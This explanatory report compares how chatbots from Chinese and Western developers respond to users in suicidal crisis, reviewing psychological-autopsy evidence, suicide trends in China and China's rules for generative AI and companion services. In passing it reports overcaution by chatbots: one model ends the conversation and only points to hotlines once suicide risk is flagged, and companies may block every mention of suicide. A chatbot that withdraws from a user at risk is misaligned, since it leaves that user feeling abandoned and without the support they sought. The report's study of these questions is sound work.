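# How AI models built in China and the West respond to mental health crises, and whether one standard can fit all

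## What a chatbot does when a user is in crisis

A chatbot such as ChatGPT, DeepSeek or Gemini is a general-purpose program that answers typed messages in ordinary language. People use it for homework, code and recipes, but they also write to it when they want to die or when they believe that strangers are reading their thoughts. Its reply then serves as a form of crisis care, whether or not anyone designed it to.

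A mental health crisis differs from a mental disorder. A person with long-standing depression may go years without a crisis, while losing a job may cause one in a person with no diagnosis. *Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez et al., 2026) defines a crisis as an acute, time-sensitive state of severe distress or raised risk that may call for urgent help. It lists six kinds: suicidal thoughts, self-harm, acute anxiety, violent thoughts, substance abuse or withdrawal, and dangerous risk-taking. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh et al., 2025) defines a crisis more loosely, in public-health terms, as distress that overwhelms a person's capacity to cope. Research on chatbots has concentrated on suicide.

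Suicide killed an estimated 727,000 people in 2021, the latest year for which the World Health Organization (WHO) has estimates, and 73% of those deaths occurred in low- and middle-income countries. The total is uncertain because only 86 of 183 member states register deaths well enough for a direct estimate, according to WHO's *Mental Health, Brain Health and Substance Use*. Statisticians model the figures for the other 97, which account for about 61% of all suicides.

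The best estimate of how many people bring suicidal thoughts to a chatbot covers only ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Based on the 800 million weekly users that Ajmani and colleagues cite, that is about 1.2 million and 560,000 people a week. OpenAI warns that because these events are so rare, small changes in method change the estimates a lot.

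Surveys cover a wider group of people, whose distress is generally milder. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports a study in which nearly a third of adults who used generative AI had sought emotional support or similar help from it, as had almost half of those in severe distress. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21 had asked a chatbot for advice when sad, angry, nervous or stressed as of November 2025, up from 13.1% a year earlier. Of those who had asked, 63% had told nobody.

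### One message from two cities

A user in Chengdu might type "I am a burden to my family and I see no way forward" in Chinese to a Chinese company's chatbot, while a user in Chicago types the same message in English to an American company's chatbot. The crisis response is what happens after the message is sent, and it has five steps.

1. Detect: the system registers that the user may be in danger.
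2. Interpret: the system treats the trouble as being of some particular kind.
3. Reply: the model writes something back.
4. Refer: the reply, or the app around it, tells the user where to find human help.
5. Notify: the operator tells somebody else, such as a parent, an emergency contact or the police.

Real systems combine some of these steps and skip others, and clinicians and developers also divide the response in other ways. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) is a safety test that scores whether a chatbot detects risk, asks questions to confirm it, guides the user to human care, converses supportively and stays within the limits of an AI. It has no separate score for interpretation, and it leaves out notification because it looks only at the model's text. Responses in Chengdu and Chicago are probably most likely to differ at those two steps.

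Risk is hard to detect here because the message contains no word for death. Clinicians often grade suicidal thoughts with the Columbia scale, which runs from a wish to be dead, through active suicidal thoughts, to a specific plan with intent (Ma, El Hachem and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls*). Taken literally, the message does not express even a wish to be dead. But the interpersonal theory of suicide traces the desire to die partly to "perceived burdensomeness", the belief that others would be better off without oneself. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026) accordingly lists talk of being a burden among the implicit signs of risk, so a good system would at least ask the user about suicidal thoughts.

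Ma and colleagues point out that how people speak of suicide also varies with religious and social taboo. Tuning a detector to the phrases people use in Chengdu would therefore be a good adaptation. A detector that caught a suicidal statement in English but missed its Chinese equivalent would do harm. People in both cities disagree about how sensitive a detector should be, since a sensitive one also flags people who are only tired and sad.

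The interpretation then shows in the reply's framing, which in this report means the explanation of the user's trouble that the reply implies. A reply can treat "I am a burden" as a symptom of depression, a quarrel within the family, a moral failing, or an injustice, such as medical bills that no household could pay. Saltz and Leibowicz describe the standard clinical approach as validating the pain, then gently questioning the belief by looking at the evidence for it with the patient. This approach treats the belief as a distortion in the patient's thinking. A reply to a user in Chengdu might start instead from what parents and children owe each other. That could fit the user's own view better, or it could push the user back into the relationship that hurts. People who work in mental health disagree about whether that risk is worse than the risk of a reply that doesn't fit the user's view.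 A reply that agrees the user has let the family down would be dangerous anywhere.

Developers can draw on safe messaging guidelines for the wording of a chatbot's reply. These are rules for talking about suicide without adding to the danger. Health bodies first wrote them for journalists, after research linked prominent and detailed reports of suicides to further deaths. Under the guidelines, writers should leave out methods, avoid presenting suicide as a solution or as the result of a single cause, and say where to find help. The guidelines do not recommend silence. WHO's *World Suicide Prevention Day 2026* (2026) uses "Start the Conversation" as its call to action, and the usual training for laypeople, known as Question, Persuade, Refer, teaches them to ask about suicide directly.

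Unlike a newspaper, a chatbot addresses one person, who may be at risk now and will write again in a minute. The guidelines cover what the chatbot must leave out, but barely address whether it should stay in the conversation, and American companies differ on this. In the policies that Saltz and Leibowicz collected in February 2026, Google's Gemini was to respond to a prompt flagged as probably suicidal by directing the user to crisis resources without continuing the conversation, while OpenAI's approach combined empathy, calming exercises and a referral to professional care. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025) warns that a chatbot which withdraws when a user voices risk may leave that user feeling dismissed or abandoned, and less inclined to seek help elsewhere. The chatbot's tone can properly vary between the two cities, but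 in either one, a user who has just confessed to being a burden has reason to take it badly if the chatbot ends the conversation.

Choosing the right crisis line is the easy part of referral. The Chicago user needs 988, the American line, and the Chengdu user needs 12356, the Chinese one. The other country's number would be useless and possibly harmful. Deciding whether to suggest turning to family is harder, because the person who wrote this message gives their family as the reason for their despair, but family is also the nearest help.

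*I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 202 American adults with recent mental health problems who had used AI for support. The most common reason for choosing AI over a person, given by 62.4%, was not wanting to burden or worry anyone. Only 40.1% said they had nobody they trusted to talk to, so many had someone but held back. Users were more likely to have contacted a trusted person afterwards if the chatbot had suggested a friend, relative or peer (odds ratio 2.00). Suggestions of professional or crisis help showed no detectable link with contacting a professional. These are correlations from self-reports in one country, so they cannot show that the suggestion caused the contact, or that it would do so in China. They do count against the assumption that giving a hotline number is a more effective referral than suggesting a friend or relative.

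Notification threatens the user's freedom more than any other step because it takes away the decision to involve someone else, which referral leaves with the user. One argument for it is that a user may tell nobody but the chatbot. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts but hid them from everyone else, including her therapist, before she died. Yet Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no company that reported self-harm cases to the police, and OpenAI cited users' privacy as its reason for not doing so. OpenAI has since added a setting that lets users name a trusted person for ChatGPT to contact if they are in distress. Chatterjee (2026), in *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find*, found that setting it up may be too much for somebody already in crisis.

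The people most at risk are also the least likely to want a chatbot to refer them elsewhere. Varadarajan and colleagues asked participants to rank six possible replies to an explicit statement of suicidal thoughts, then scored how strongly each person preferred crisis resources or a handover to a human over continued conversation. The average score was +1.30 among people with no suicidal thoughts in the past year, and +0.07, close to indifference, among people with two or more markers of risk. One in five of all participants had been afraid of what might happen if they told a professional. One of them was caring for a husband with Alzheimer's disease and had nobody else to watch him during their own hospital stay. A law might require an operator in Chengdu to call a user's parent while an operator in Chicago lets the user decide, and it is not clear which user would be safer.

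### Norms and failures

If the Chengdu chatbot answers the message with cheerful advice about time management, it may have missed the hint, or it may reliably treat talk of family burden as an everyday complaint, even when the danger is plain. Missing the hint is a capability failure, which developers can repair with more and better examples. Reliably treating such talk as an everyday complaint is a safety norm, meaning a stable pattern in how a model treats a kind of risk, whether somebody wrote the pattern down or the model learned it. Changing a norm requires persuading people that the model ought to respond differently.

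Capability failures are most common when users express distress indirectly. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues tested five models on more than 2,000 messages and found that several were generally reliable in responding to explicit disclosures, but all five handled indirect or ambiguous signals poorly. A test can show what norm a chatbot follows only if the chatbot has recognized the crisis. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) comes close to meeting that condition. It audits 17 chatbots from eight companies in 2,550 scripted English conversations. Each conversation opened with a disclosure of suicidal thoughts, and in 99.7% of them the chatbot recommended outside help in its first reply. The scripted user then declined, up to ten times. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 kept recommending outside help through an average of 0.01 refusals,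 compared with 9.94 for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash.

Both models had just responded to the danger, so a failure to recognize it cannot explain that gap. The Claude models also kept asking about the user's safety in nearly every reply, so they had not lost track of the danger. The gap looks like a difference in norms. Because it is between two American companies, a difference between one Chinese model and one American model may not be due to nationality either. Nepal and colleagues tested models without the instructions and safety layers that consumer apps may add, so the apps may behave differently.

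*AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reports research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but frequently failed to refer users to help. The missing referrals could reflect a norm of listening first or a failure to connect spotting distress with making a referral, and counting them does not show which.

### Where the behaviour comes from

A language model's training begins with pretraining, in which the developer adjusts the model's internal numbers until it gets good at predicting what comes next in an enormous body of writing. People writing in Chinese and English say different things about being a burden to one's family, so the model may pick up different habits in the two languages before anyone decides how it should respond to a crisis.

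The next step is fine-tuning, in which people write good answers and rate the model's own, and the developer adjusts the model to make the preferred kind of answer more likely. For its 2025 update, OpenAI drew on more than 170 clinicians, some of whom wrote ideal replies and some of whom rated the model's. Experts agreed on whether a reply was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time, so there was no single clinical standard for the model to learn, and whoever picks the raters has some influence on the norm it learns.

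A written policy sets out what raters and automated graders should look for. OpenAI publishes a general policy, the Model Spec, and also uses more detailed guides to good and bad replies in sensitive conversations. Of the six developers that Saltz and Leibowicz compared, only DeepSeek, the one Chinese company among them, had no public policy on self-harm. Its models may still follow norms, but outsiders have to infer them from the models' behaviour.

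An app adds a product layer to the finished model, made up of filters, hidden instructions ("system prompts"), hotline look-ups and pop-ups. Anthropic runs a separate classifier that triggers a crisis banner. According to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025), OpenAI began to pass conversations with signs of acute distress to a slower reasoning model. The same model can therefore treat the same message differently in the company's app and through the programming interface that other businesses use. Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026) set out to measure this difference in *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*. A model released for download keeps its training but not the app's safeguards, so the user in Chicago may be talking to a Chinese model without any of the app protections its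 developer built for users in Chengdu.

A government can influence all of this by restricting the training text, dictating parts of the policy, requiring a pop-up, or letting a bereaved family sue. The national regime is the set of laws, regulators, standards and liability rules under which a developer releases a model. The factual question is whether models differ by national regime after accounting for the language of the conversation, the product layer and ordinary differences between companies. The moral question is whether anyone can defend a universal baseline, a minimum crisis response owed to every user regardless of country, language or developer. Agreement among the models would not answer the moral question, since every developer could have adopted the same bad practice.

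## Whether a suicidal crisis is the same thing in different countries

When a chatbot answers the user in Chicago by mentioning depression and giving the number of a crisis line, the reply rests on an argument that American clinicians rarely need to spell out:

1. A suicidal crisis is normally a symptom of a mental disorder.
2. Professionals are the best people to treat mental disorders.
3. So the right reply names a possible disorder and refers the user to professionals.

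If the first premise is true in Chicago but not in Chengdu, a reply that is right for someone in Chicago could be wrong for someone in Chengdu. The premise is hard to test because the people whose diagnoses matter most have died and can no longer be assessed.

### How researchers diagnose the dead

A psychological autopsy reconstructs the mental state of a person who died by suicide from interviews with people who knew them. *A psychological autopsy study of suicide among Inuit in Nunavut* recounts that the psychologist Edwin Shneidman developed the method to help investigators classify suspicious deaths. Researchers soon began using it to study the causes of suicide. An interviewer asks a parent, spouse, sibling or friend for the story of the death, then has them answer a standard diagnostic questionnaire on the dead person's behalf, including whether the person had stopped sleeping or lost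 interest in things. If the answers meet the criteria for a disorder, the researchers record a diagnosis. In the better studies, interviewers put the same questions to people who knew members of a comparison group, such as living neighbours or people who died in accidents.

Relatives can understate or overstate the problems of someone who died by suicide. *Differences between children and adolescents who commit suicide and their peers* points out that families tend to remember the dead kindly, which hides problems, but that a label of depression may also help them explain the death. The suicide researchers Pirkis, Nicholas and Gunnell add that bereaved people have gone over the events before a suicide in great detail, which distorts their recall. The interviewer also usually knows how the person died. In China's national study, family members and close associates gave conflicting diagnostic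 information in 199 of the 842 cases where researchers had reached both.

Even with perfect informants, the diagnosis itself would be a problem. The American diagnostic manual, DSM-5, requires five of nine symptoms for major depression, and one of the nine is suicidal thinking or behaviour. Maung (2021), in *Mental Disorder and Suicide*, imagines two people who are alike except that one is suicidal. If both develop the same further symptoms, one at a time, the suicidal person reaches the threshold first. Some of the link between depression and suicide is therefore true by definition. Maung doesn't think all of it is. The association remains when researchers leave out the suicide item, and the criteria for schizophrenia do not mention suicide, so the link between schizophrenia and suicide is plausibly causal.

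### Nine in ten or six in ten

The usual Western estimate is that about 90% of people who die by suicide had a mental disorder. *Psychological autopsy studies of suicide* (2003) reviewed 76 studies and found a median of 91% in studies without a comparison group. In studies with a comparison group, the median was 90% among people who died by suicide and 27% among controls. *Psychiatric diagnoses in 3275 suicides* pooled 27 studies and found 87.3%. Harkavy-Friedman (2020) explains in *Ask Dr. Jill*, written for an American suicide-prevention charity, that the figure covers conditions a clinician could have diagnosed. It therefore does not mean that nine in ten had been patients.

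*Psychiatric diagnoses in 3275 suicides* suggests that researchers may have missed a disorder in the remaining cases. That is possible, but treating every suicide without a diagnosis as a missed diagnosis makes the first premise impossible to refute.

The best-known counterexample comes from China. *Risk factors for suicide in China* (Phillips, Yang and colleagues, 2002) compared 519 people who died by suicide with 536 who died of other injuries at 23 sites around the country. *Understanding the Unique Characteristics of Suicide in China* (Yang, Phillips and colleagues, 2005) covered 895 suicides from the same project, including those 519, and found a mental disorder in 62.9%. The share was about 75% among city dwellers of both sexes, 65% among rural men and 54% among rural women. Among rural women aged 10 to 29, it was only 39%.

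*Psychiatric morbidity and suicidal behaviour in low- and middle-income countries* (Knipe, Williams and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 112 studies from 26 countries, covering 4,996 suicide deaths and 30,030 people who had harmed themselves and survived. Only six studies of deaths met its quality standard and reported the overall prevalence of psychiatric disorder. Their pooled estimate was that 58% of the people who died had a disorder, with a 95% confidence interval of 46% to 71%. It is a stretch to apply that figure to poorer countries in general, as people often do, because four of the six studies are Chinese and supply 1,638 of the 1,798 deaths. The other two come from India and Indonesia. The individual estimates range from 30% in one of the Chinese studies to 80% in the Indonesian one, and the paper's plausible range for a new study in a new setting is 13% to 100%.

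In an editorial, *Rethinking the Role of Mental Illness in Suicide* (2010), the psychiatrist Michael Phillips, who helped lead the Chinese national study, examined whether the gap between 90% and roughly 60% is real. Some of the explanations he considered would mean the Chinese figure is too low. Few Chinese people with a mental illness ever received treatment, so researchers had no clinical records to check relatives' accounts against. A second large study, of 392 rural suicides aged 15 to 34, found a disorder in 48%, but its interviewers were not psychiatrists. They probably missed some cases, because they found a disorder in only 3.8% of the comparison group, while psychiatrists surveying people of similar age had found 12.5%. But the national study's teams did include psychiatrists, and they found a disorder in 45% of the young adults who died by suicide.

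Other explanations point to real differences. Yang and colleagues found alcohol or drug problems in 8.8% of their cases, against an average of 37.1% in Western studies. Chinese researchers also mostly left out personality disorders because they doubted the American definitions were valid in China. Including them would narrow the gap but probably not close it. *Suicide in the absence of mental disorder* (Milner, Sveticic and De Leo, 2013) covers nine studies from several countries that did assess personality disorders, and about 37% of the suicides in them still had no diagnosis.

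Differences in diagnostic tools alone explain the variation poorly, since all six studies that Knipe and colleagues rated highly used the same structured interview and their results still varied by 50 percentage points. Interviewers can apply the same tool differently, but the differences within the Chinese national study are harder to attribute to method. It used one questionnaire and found a disorder in three-quarters of urban women who died and in 39% of young rural women. For this gap to be an artefact, relatives in villages would have to conceal or overlook illness in young women far more often than relatives in cities did. That could account for part of the difference, but is unlikely to account for all of it.

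The Western figure of 90% may also be too high. *Population attributable fractions of psychiatric disorders for suicide* (Arafat, Arya and colleagues, 2026) cites one pooled estimate of 81% and another, for middle-aged adults, of 58%, both drawn mainly from rich countries. Psychiatric disorder is probably less common among people who die by suicide in China, particularly young rural women, but the difference is probably smaller than "90% against 60%" suggests.

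### How many deaths disorder accounts for

Counting diagnoses among the dead is the wrong way to measure how much disorder matters, because some of those people would have had a disorder anyway. Epidemiologists use the population attributable fraction: the share of deaths that would not happen if the disorder vanished, assuming that it causes the extra risk. Arafat and colleagues calculate it as

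$$\text{PAF} = \frac{P_e(\text{OR}-1)}{1+P_e(\text{OR}-1)}$$

where $P_e$ is the proportion of the general population with a disorder and OR is the odds ratio, which compares the odds of suicide with and without one. In their ten better studies from low- and middle-income countries, $P_e$ was 13.1% and the fraction came out at 62.1%, which implies an odds ratio of about 13.5. For depression alone the fraction was 23.0%.

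The 2003 review, whose evidence came largely from rich countries, put the fraction for any disorder between 47% and 74%, so the two groups of countries look similar on this measure. Arafat and colleagues warn that their estimate is probably too high, because studies that found no link seem to have gone unpublished. They also found no eligible studies from 119 of 127 countries. Phillips and colleagues found that the strongest predictor of suicide in China was a high score for depressive symptoms, so the Chinese data do not show that mental illness hardly matters there.

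The seven other predictors were, in order, a previous attempt, acute stress at the time of death, low quality of life, chronic stress, a severe conflict with someone in the last two days, and suicidal behaviour by a relative or by a friend. Suicide was more common among people with more risk factors. None of the 265 people with one factor or none had died by suicide, compared with 109 of the 114 people with six or more. Half the sample had died by suicide, so these proportions are not estimates of a person's risk. Phillips and colleagues concluded that the risk factors in China do not differ greatly from those in the West, although the people who die by suicide do differ greatly.

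The first premise therefore holds only in a weaker form. Disorder contributes to a large share of suicides wherever researchers have looked, but "normally a symptom" is too strong for some large groups. It may also be too strong for the living people a chatbot talks to, as opposed to those who have died by suicide. WHO cites indications that more than 20 people attempt suicide for every adult who dies by it. Knipe and colleagues estimated that 45% of people in poorer countries who had harmed themselves and survived had a disorder, but results varied even more across the studies behind that estimate than across the studies of deaths.

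### Whether treatment is the answer

The evidence above gives less support than one might expect to the second premise, that professionals treat disorders best. An attributable fraction estimates the share of suicides that would not happen if disorder disappeared, which no clinic can achieve. The evidence on what clinics can achieve comes mostly from rich countries. Itua, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *Are we Using the Right Evidence to Inform Suicide Prevention*, warn that approaches developed there may not work in poorer countries.

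The Chinese national study can't settle the matter because few people in it had received treatment. Of the 563 people with a disorder, 13.5% had seen a mental health professional. The figure was 57% among the 85 with schizophrenia or another psychosis. Those people still died, but a study of deaths doesn't include the patients whom treatment saved.

Suicide rates in the Chinese countryside were three to four times those in the cities. If a lack of psychiatric care explained this gap, rural people with a disorder should have been much less likely than urban people to have seen a professional. In the study, they were only slightly less likely (12.3% against 17.1%, a difference that could be due to chance). Yang and colleagues concluded that a lack of services was not an important cause of the higher rural rate. Phillips likewise argues in his editorial that training village doctors to recognise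 depression may be worthwhile for other reasons, but will not help somebody in the middle of a furious argument with their spouse. He would put more effort into family and community support and into teaching young people to handle conflict.

Psychiatric care is still appropriate for a user with psychosis or severe depression, but the second premise covers only crises in which there is a disorder to treat. Arafat and colleagues also suggest that trained lay counsellors might provide some of the treatment where clinicians are scarce.

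The argument is weakest in the step to its conclusion. A reply that names a disorder has to name a particular one, and chatbots and worried friends both tend to name depression. In the better studies from poorer countries, 25% of the people who died by suicide had a mood disorder, the category that includes depression. The figure was 35% in the Chinese national study and between 43% and 59% in the mainly Western reviews that Knipe and colleagues cite. A model that told every suicidal user "this sounds like depression" would be guessing, with roughly even odds of being right in the West and lower odds in China. A model can refer users to a crisis line without guessing, because crisis lines take calls from people who have just lost a job or a marriage, and the person answering can help without a diagnosis.

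### Rates that fell without a cure

China's recent history suggests that suicide is not simply the end point of mental illness, and that a country can reduce suicide without having less mental illness or treating more of it.

In the 1990s, China's pattern of suicide was unlike that of almost any other country. Yang and colleagues give an average rate of 23 per 100,000 people a year for 1990 to 2000, after correcting for unreported deaths. Women's rate was higher than men's (26.3 against 20.1), whereas in developed countries men's rate was more than two and a half times women's. Women's higher rate in China was due to suicides among rural women, which peaked between the ages of 20 and 34. In Chinese cities men had the higher rate, as they do elsewhere, but only slightly.

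The suicide rate then fell. *Impact of Position in Family on Suicide* cites an estimate of 7.2 per 100,000 for 2017, down 65% from 20.9 in 1990, though the rate among rural men aged 15 to 34 rose between 2005 and 2019. *The disability-adjusted life years attributable to mental disorders and self-harm in China* finds that the years of healthy life lost to self-harm fell by 67.1% among women and 45.8% among men between 1990 and 2021, and that women's share of the loss fell from 51.9% to 39.5%. *Factors associated with suicide risk among Chinese adults*, which followed 512,715 mostly middle-aged people for about ten years from the mid-2000s, also found the more familiar pattern of a higher suicide rate among men. Men made up 41% of the participants and 51.3% of the 520 suicides, so their rate was about one and a half times women's.

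China's pattern has moved towards the world's. *Global, regional, and national burden of suicide, 1990–2021* (Weaver, Bertolacci and colleagues, 2025) estimates that 519,000 males and 227,000 females died by suicide worldwide in 2021. It puts the global rate at 9.0 per 100,000, down from 14.9 in 1990. Our World in Data's *Suicide rate, 2000 to 2021* (2024), which uses WHO estimates, shows Asia's rate falling from 14.4 to 8.6 while North America's rose from 9.0 to 11.0. These comparisons depend on how countries record deaths. Weaver and colleagues had to add about 25% to the suicides registered for 2015, mostly by reassigning deaths that officials had filed as "undetermined intent". *How many people die by suicide each year* (Meda, 2025) disputes WHO's global total because of underreporting. But underreporting would have to have grown enormously to explain a fall as steep as China's.

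Over the same three decades, the years of healthy life that China lost to mental disorders rose by 35.7%. This is a modelled total for a growing population, so it does not prove that the average person became more ill, but it does make it hard to argue that suicide fell because mental illness did. Researchers have proposed several other causes: young women moved to cities, away from farm chemicals and from households where they had little power; incomes and education rose; and the government restricted some of the most toxic pesticides. Better treatment of depression may also have contributed. Nobody has cleanly separated the effects of these changes, because they happened at the same time.

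Pesticides accounted for 58% of the deaths in the national study and 79% of those among young rural women. Sri Lanka provides clearer evidence of how access to pesticides affects suicide rates. In the mid-1990s it had one of the highest suicide rates in the world. The government banned the most hazardous pesticides in stages, and the national rate roughly halved within ten years, without a comparable expansion of psychiatric care. A before-and-after comparison of one country cannot rule out other causes, but Knipe and colleagues consider national pesticide bans effective in reducing suicide deaths. Weaver and colleagues conclude the same about restricting access to lethal means more generally.

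### Bodily complaints and low mood

A crisis can also look different because people describe it differently. An idiom of distress is a locally shared way of expressing suffering, such as describing it as bodily pain or exhaustion. If a user in Chengdu writes about headaches and tiredness where a user in Chicago would write about sadness, a listener trained on descriptions of sadness may miss the Chengdu user's distress.

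Clinical studies do find an average difference in the symptoms patients report. *Somatic in the East, Psychological in the West* (Sakai, An and colleagues, 2025) summarises the main studies. Parker and colleagues (2001) found that 60% of depressed Malaysian Chinese patients presented with bodily symptoms, against 13% of depressed white Australians. The Chinese patients were also less likely to acknowledge psychological symptoms. Ryder and colleagues (2008) found that patients in China reported more bodily symptoms and Canadian patients of European descent more psychological ones, both in interviews and in their own accounts of their problems. The most widely accepted explanation is stigma, because a person can ask for help with fatigue without being called mentally ill.

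A gap of 47 percentage points is large for this kind of research, but the two groups in Parker's study still overlap by 53% on whether patients presented with bodily symptoms. About one in eight of the Australians did, and assuming that a Chinese patient would do so would have been wrong for four in ten of the Malaysian Chinese patients. All the patients had already reached a clinic, and Malaysian Chinese patients around 2000 are an imperfect guide to what a 20-year-old in Chengdu types into a phone at night. A patient who reports bodily symptoms may also be in despair. What patients mention first depends on what they think the listener treats, and a direct question about mood or suicide may get a direct answer.

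The difference in expression may also affect the disputed 60%. If a Chinese woman's relatives remember her exhaustion and stomach pains, but the questionnaire asks about sadness, the interviewer may record no disorder. Phillips raises this possibility in his editorial and recommends adapting the questions while keeping the diagnostic criteria. If he is right, some of the missing 30 percentage points are undetected depression. Critics of global psychiatry go further and doubt the criteria themselves. They argue that a diagnosis devised in one culture may not be valid in another (the "category fallacy"), so some of the detected depression may be something else.

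### Ambivalence and time

A model can answer the user without settling that dispute. Whether a suicidal person survives depends largely on whether they are certain they want to die and on how long the worst moment lasts. The evidence on both is more consistent across countries than the evidence on diagnosis.

Many of the people in the Chinese national study seem not to have been determined to die. In 9.9% of cases somebody else was present during the act, and in another 9.4% the person sought help immediately afterwards. Yang and colleagues estimated that about a third of those who died might have survived in a country where the means at hand were less lethal and emergency care was better. This is a rough inference from behaviour, and it applies best to the impulsive crises of young rural women, 43% of whom had no disorder and were under high acute stress when they died. People with a disorder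 tended to have been under more stress for longer, with less of a sudden trigger.

Separate evidence comes from restricting access to suicide methods. Sri Lanka's suicide rate fell by half, and Yang and colleagues cite research from other countries in which restrictions lowered the overall rate as well as deaths by the restricted method. They argue that if nearly everyone who attempted suicide were determined to die, people would switch to another method and a ban would barely change the overall rate. An obstacle or a delay can therefore save people whether or not they have a disorder.

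So when a user feels like a burden, a model should first ask about suicidal thoughts and then find out how immediate the danger is. If there is danger, it should help the user put distance between themselves and anything they might use to harm themselves, and find someone to stay with them for the next few hours. It can leave explaining the crisis until later. A user in either city may be depressed, have had a terrible fight with a parent, or both, and a model that opens with a diagnosis is guessing at the cause, which is what varies most between the two cities.

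## What Chinese rules require of a model

Rules that China adopted in 2023 apply to almost every chatbot that a company offers to the Chinese public, and they barely address suicide. Newer rules, in force since 15 July 2026, go much further but apply only to companion services, which are AI products designed for continuing emotional interaction. These rules require operators to soothe a user in extreme distress, and to contact a relative or other named person if the user clearly intends suicide.

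### The rules for every public chatbot

The Interim Measures for generative AI services (*生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法*), from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, took effect on 15 August 2023. Six other state bodies approved the text. The measures cover any service that generates text, images, audio or video for the public in China, but exempt organisations that build or use generative AI without offering it to the public.

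Under Article 4 of the measures, providers must uphold the "core socialist values", an official list of twelve that includes harmony, patriotism and friendliness. They must not generate content that incites subversion, harms the country's image, undermines social stability or spreads harmful falsehoods. The clause most relevant to a suicidal crisis bans endangering the physical and mental health of others. A chatbot would breach it by urging a user to die, but probably not by answering "I am a burden to my family" with tips on time management, because the ban covers harm done and creates no duty to help.

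Chinese regulators tend to leave the details of testing to technical standards. *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* (Singer and Sheehan, 2026) explains that companies had no concrete test procedure until TC260, the regulator's standards committee, issued one some months after the 2023 measures. That safety standard lists 31 risks that companies must test for, including harm to physical and mental health.

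The China Media Project (2025), a research group that studies Chinese media, read the sample test questions for that risk. The questions were overwhelmingly about preventing the spread of false health information, and none concerned suicide. The group concluded that the government seemed more worried about health-related unrest than about any one person's health.

The samples support that reading, but a company can test for more than they cover. When the group's researcher mentioned dark thoughts to DeepSeek, Doubao and Ernie, all three recommended seeking professional help or talking to a trusted person, so some developers had evidently gone beyond the sample questions. The finding also dates from September 2025, before a formal national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect that November. Companies may now work from different questions.

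### What a companion service must do in a crisis

The Cyberspace Administration and four other government bodies issued the companion rules on 10 April 2026, partly in response to American deaths. Singer and Sheehan report that Chinese policy discussions frequently cited a Florida mother's lawsuit against Character.AI, an American companion service, over her son's suicide, and that China had seen no case as widely publicised.

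Geopolitechs' *China Rolls Out Interim Regulations on AI Human-Like Interaction Services* (2026) gives a full English translation. The main crisis duties are in Article 13, which has a general duty and two levels of response:

- Providers must promptly identify safety risks to users, while protecting their privacy.
- If a user develops "extreme emotions", the provider must promptly generate content that soothes the user and encourages them to seek help.
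- If a user clearly expresses an intention to commit suicide or self-harm, is in some other extreme situation that threatens life or health, or faces a major loss of property, the provider must intervene, for example by offering assistance, and promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact.

Article 12 requires providers to have users register and give necessary information such as their age and a guardian or emergency contact. Zhang Jiyu, a law and technology scholar at Renmin University, described the same graded approach in Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026), with a supportive reply for general risks and an alert to a designated contact for serious ones.

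The message from Chengdu expresses no clear intention to die. At most it shows extreme emotion, a term the rules don't define, so the provider would have to offer some soothing words and encourage the user to seek help. But if the model asks about suicide, as it should, and the user says yes, the provider may have to contact the family the user feels they are burdening, and Article 13 makes no exception for a contact who is part of the problem.

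It is also unclear how definite the user's "yes" has to be. Article 13 has no scale like the one clinicians use to grade suicidal thoughts, and translations differ on the trigger. In the Geopolitechs translation, the trigger is a user who "clearly expresses an intention". In the Japanese version by the law firm City-Yuwa, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), it is an extreme state that is clearly shown, which could include a user who never states an intention.

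Article 8 bars providers from generating content that encourages, glorifies or insinuates suicide or self-harm and so damages users' health. The ban should not cover asking a user directly about suicide, since the question doesn't encourage it and does no obvious damage. But the article doesn't expressly exempt such questions, and a nervous company might filter out every mention of suicide, leaving its model unable to ask.

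The rules don't specify how a model should interpret the user's trouble. A reply could treat it as depression, a family quarrel or the result of debt and still comply with Article 13, as long as it soothed the user and encouraged them to seek help.

### The human who would have taken over

The Cyberspace Administration of China had first proposed more demanding rules. Its draft, *国家互联网信息办公室关于《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见的通知* (2025), which it opened to public comment on 27 December 2025, put most of the crisis duties in Article 11.

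| Matter | Draft, December 2025 | Final text, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Assess users' emotions and their dependence on the product | Identify safety risks that users face |
| Serious distress | Prepared replies that soothe, encourage seeking help and offer ways to get professional help | Content that soothes and encourages seeking help |
| Clear suicidal intent | A human takes over the conversation, and the provider contacts a guardian or emergency contact | The provider intervenes, for example by offering assistance, and contacts a guardian or emergency contact |
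| Who registers a contact | Minors and older people | Users in general |
| Major loss of property | Prepared reply, plus notification if the user is elderly | Same response as to clear suicidal intent |

The most striking change from the draft is the removal of the requirement that a human take over the conversation. Singer and Sheehan, who wrote while the draft was under revision, called the requirement logistically complicated. They also cited an objection from Jeremy Daum, a scholar of Chinese law, that a stranger suddenly appearing in a sensitive conversation the user thought was private could make matters worse. Many people confide in a chatbot because they think no human is listening, and a takeover would show them otherwise in the middle of a crisis.

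On the other hand, a person can notice things a model misses and can stay with the user until help arrives. But the draft did not require the person who took over to have any training in crisis work, so that person might have been a content moderator.

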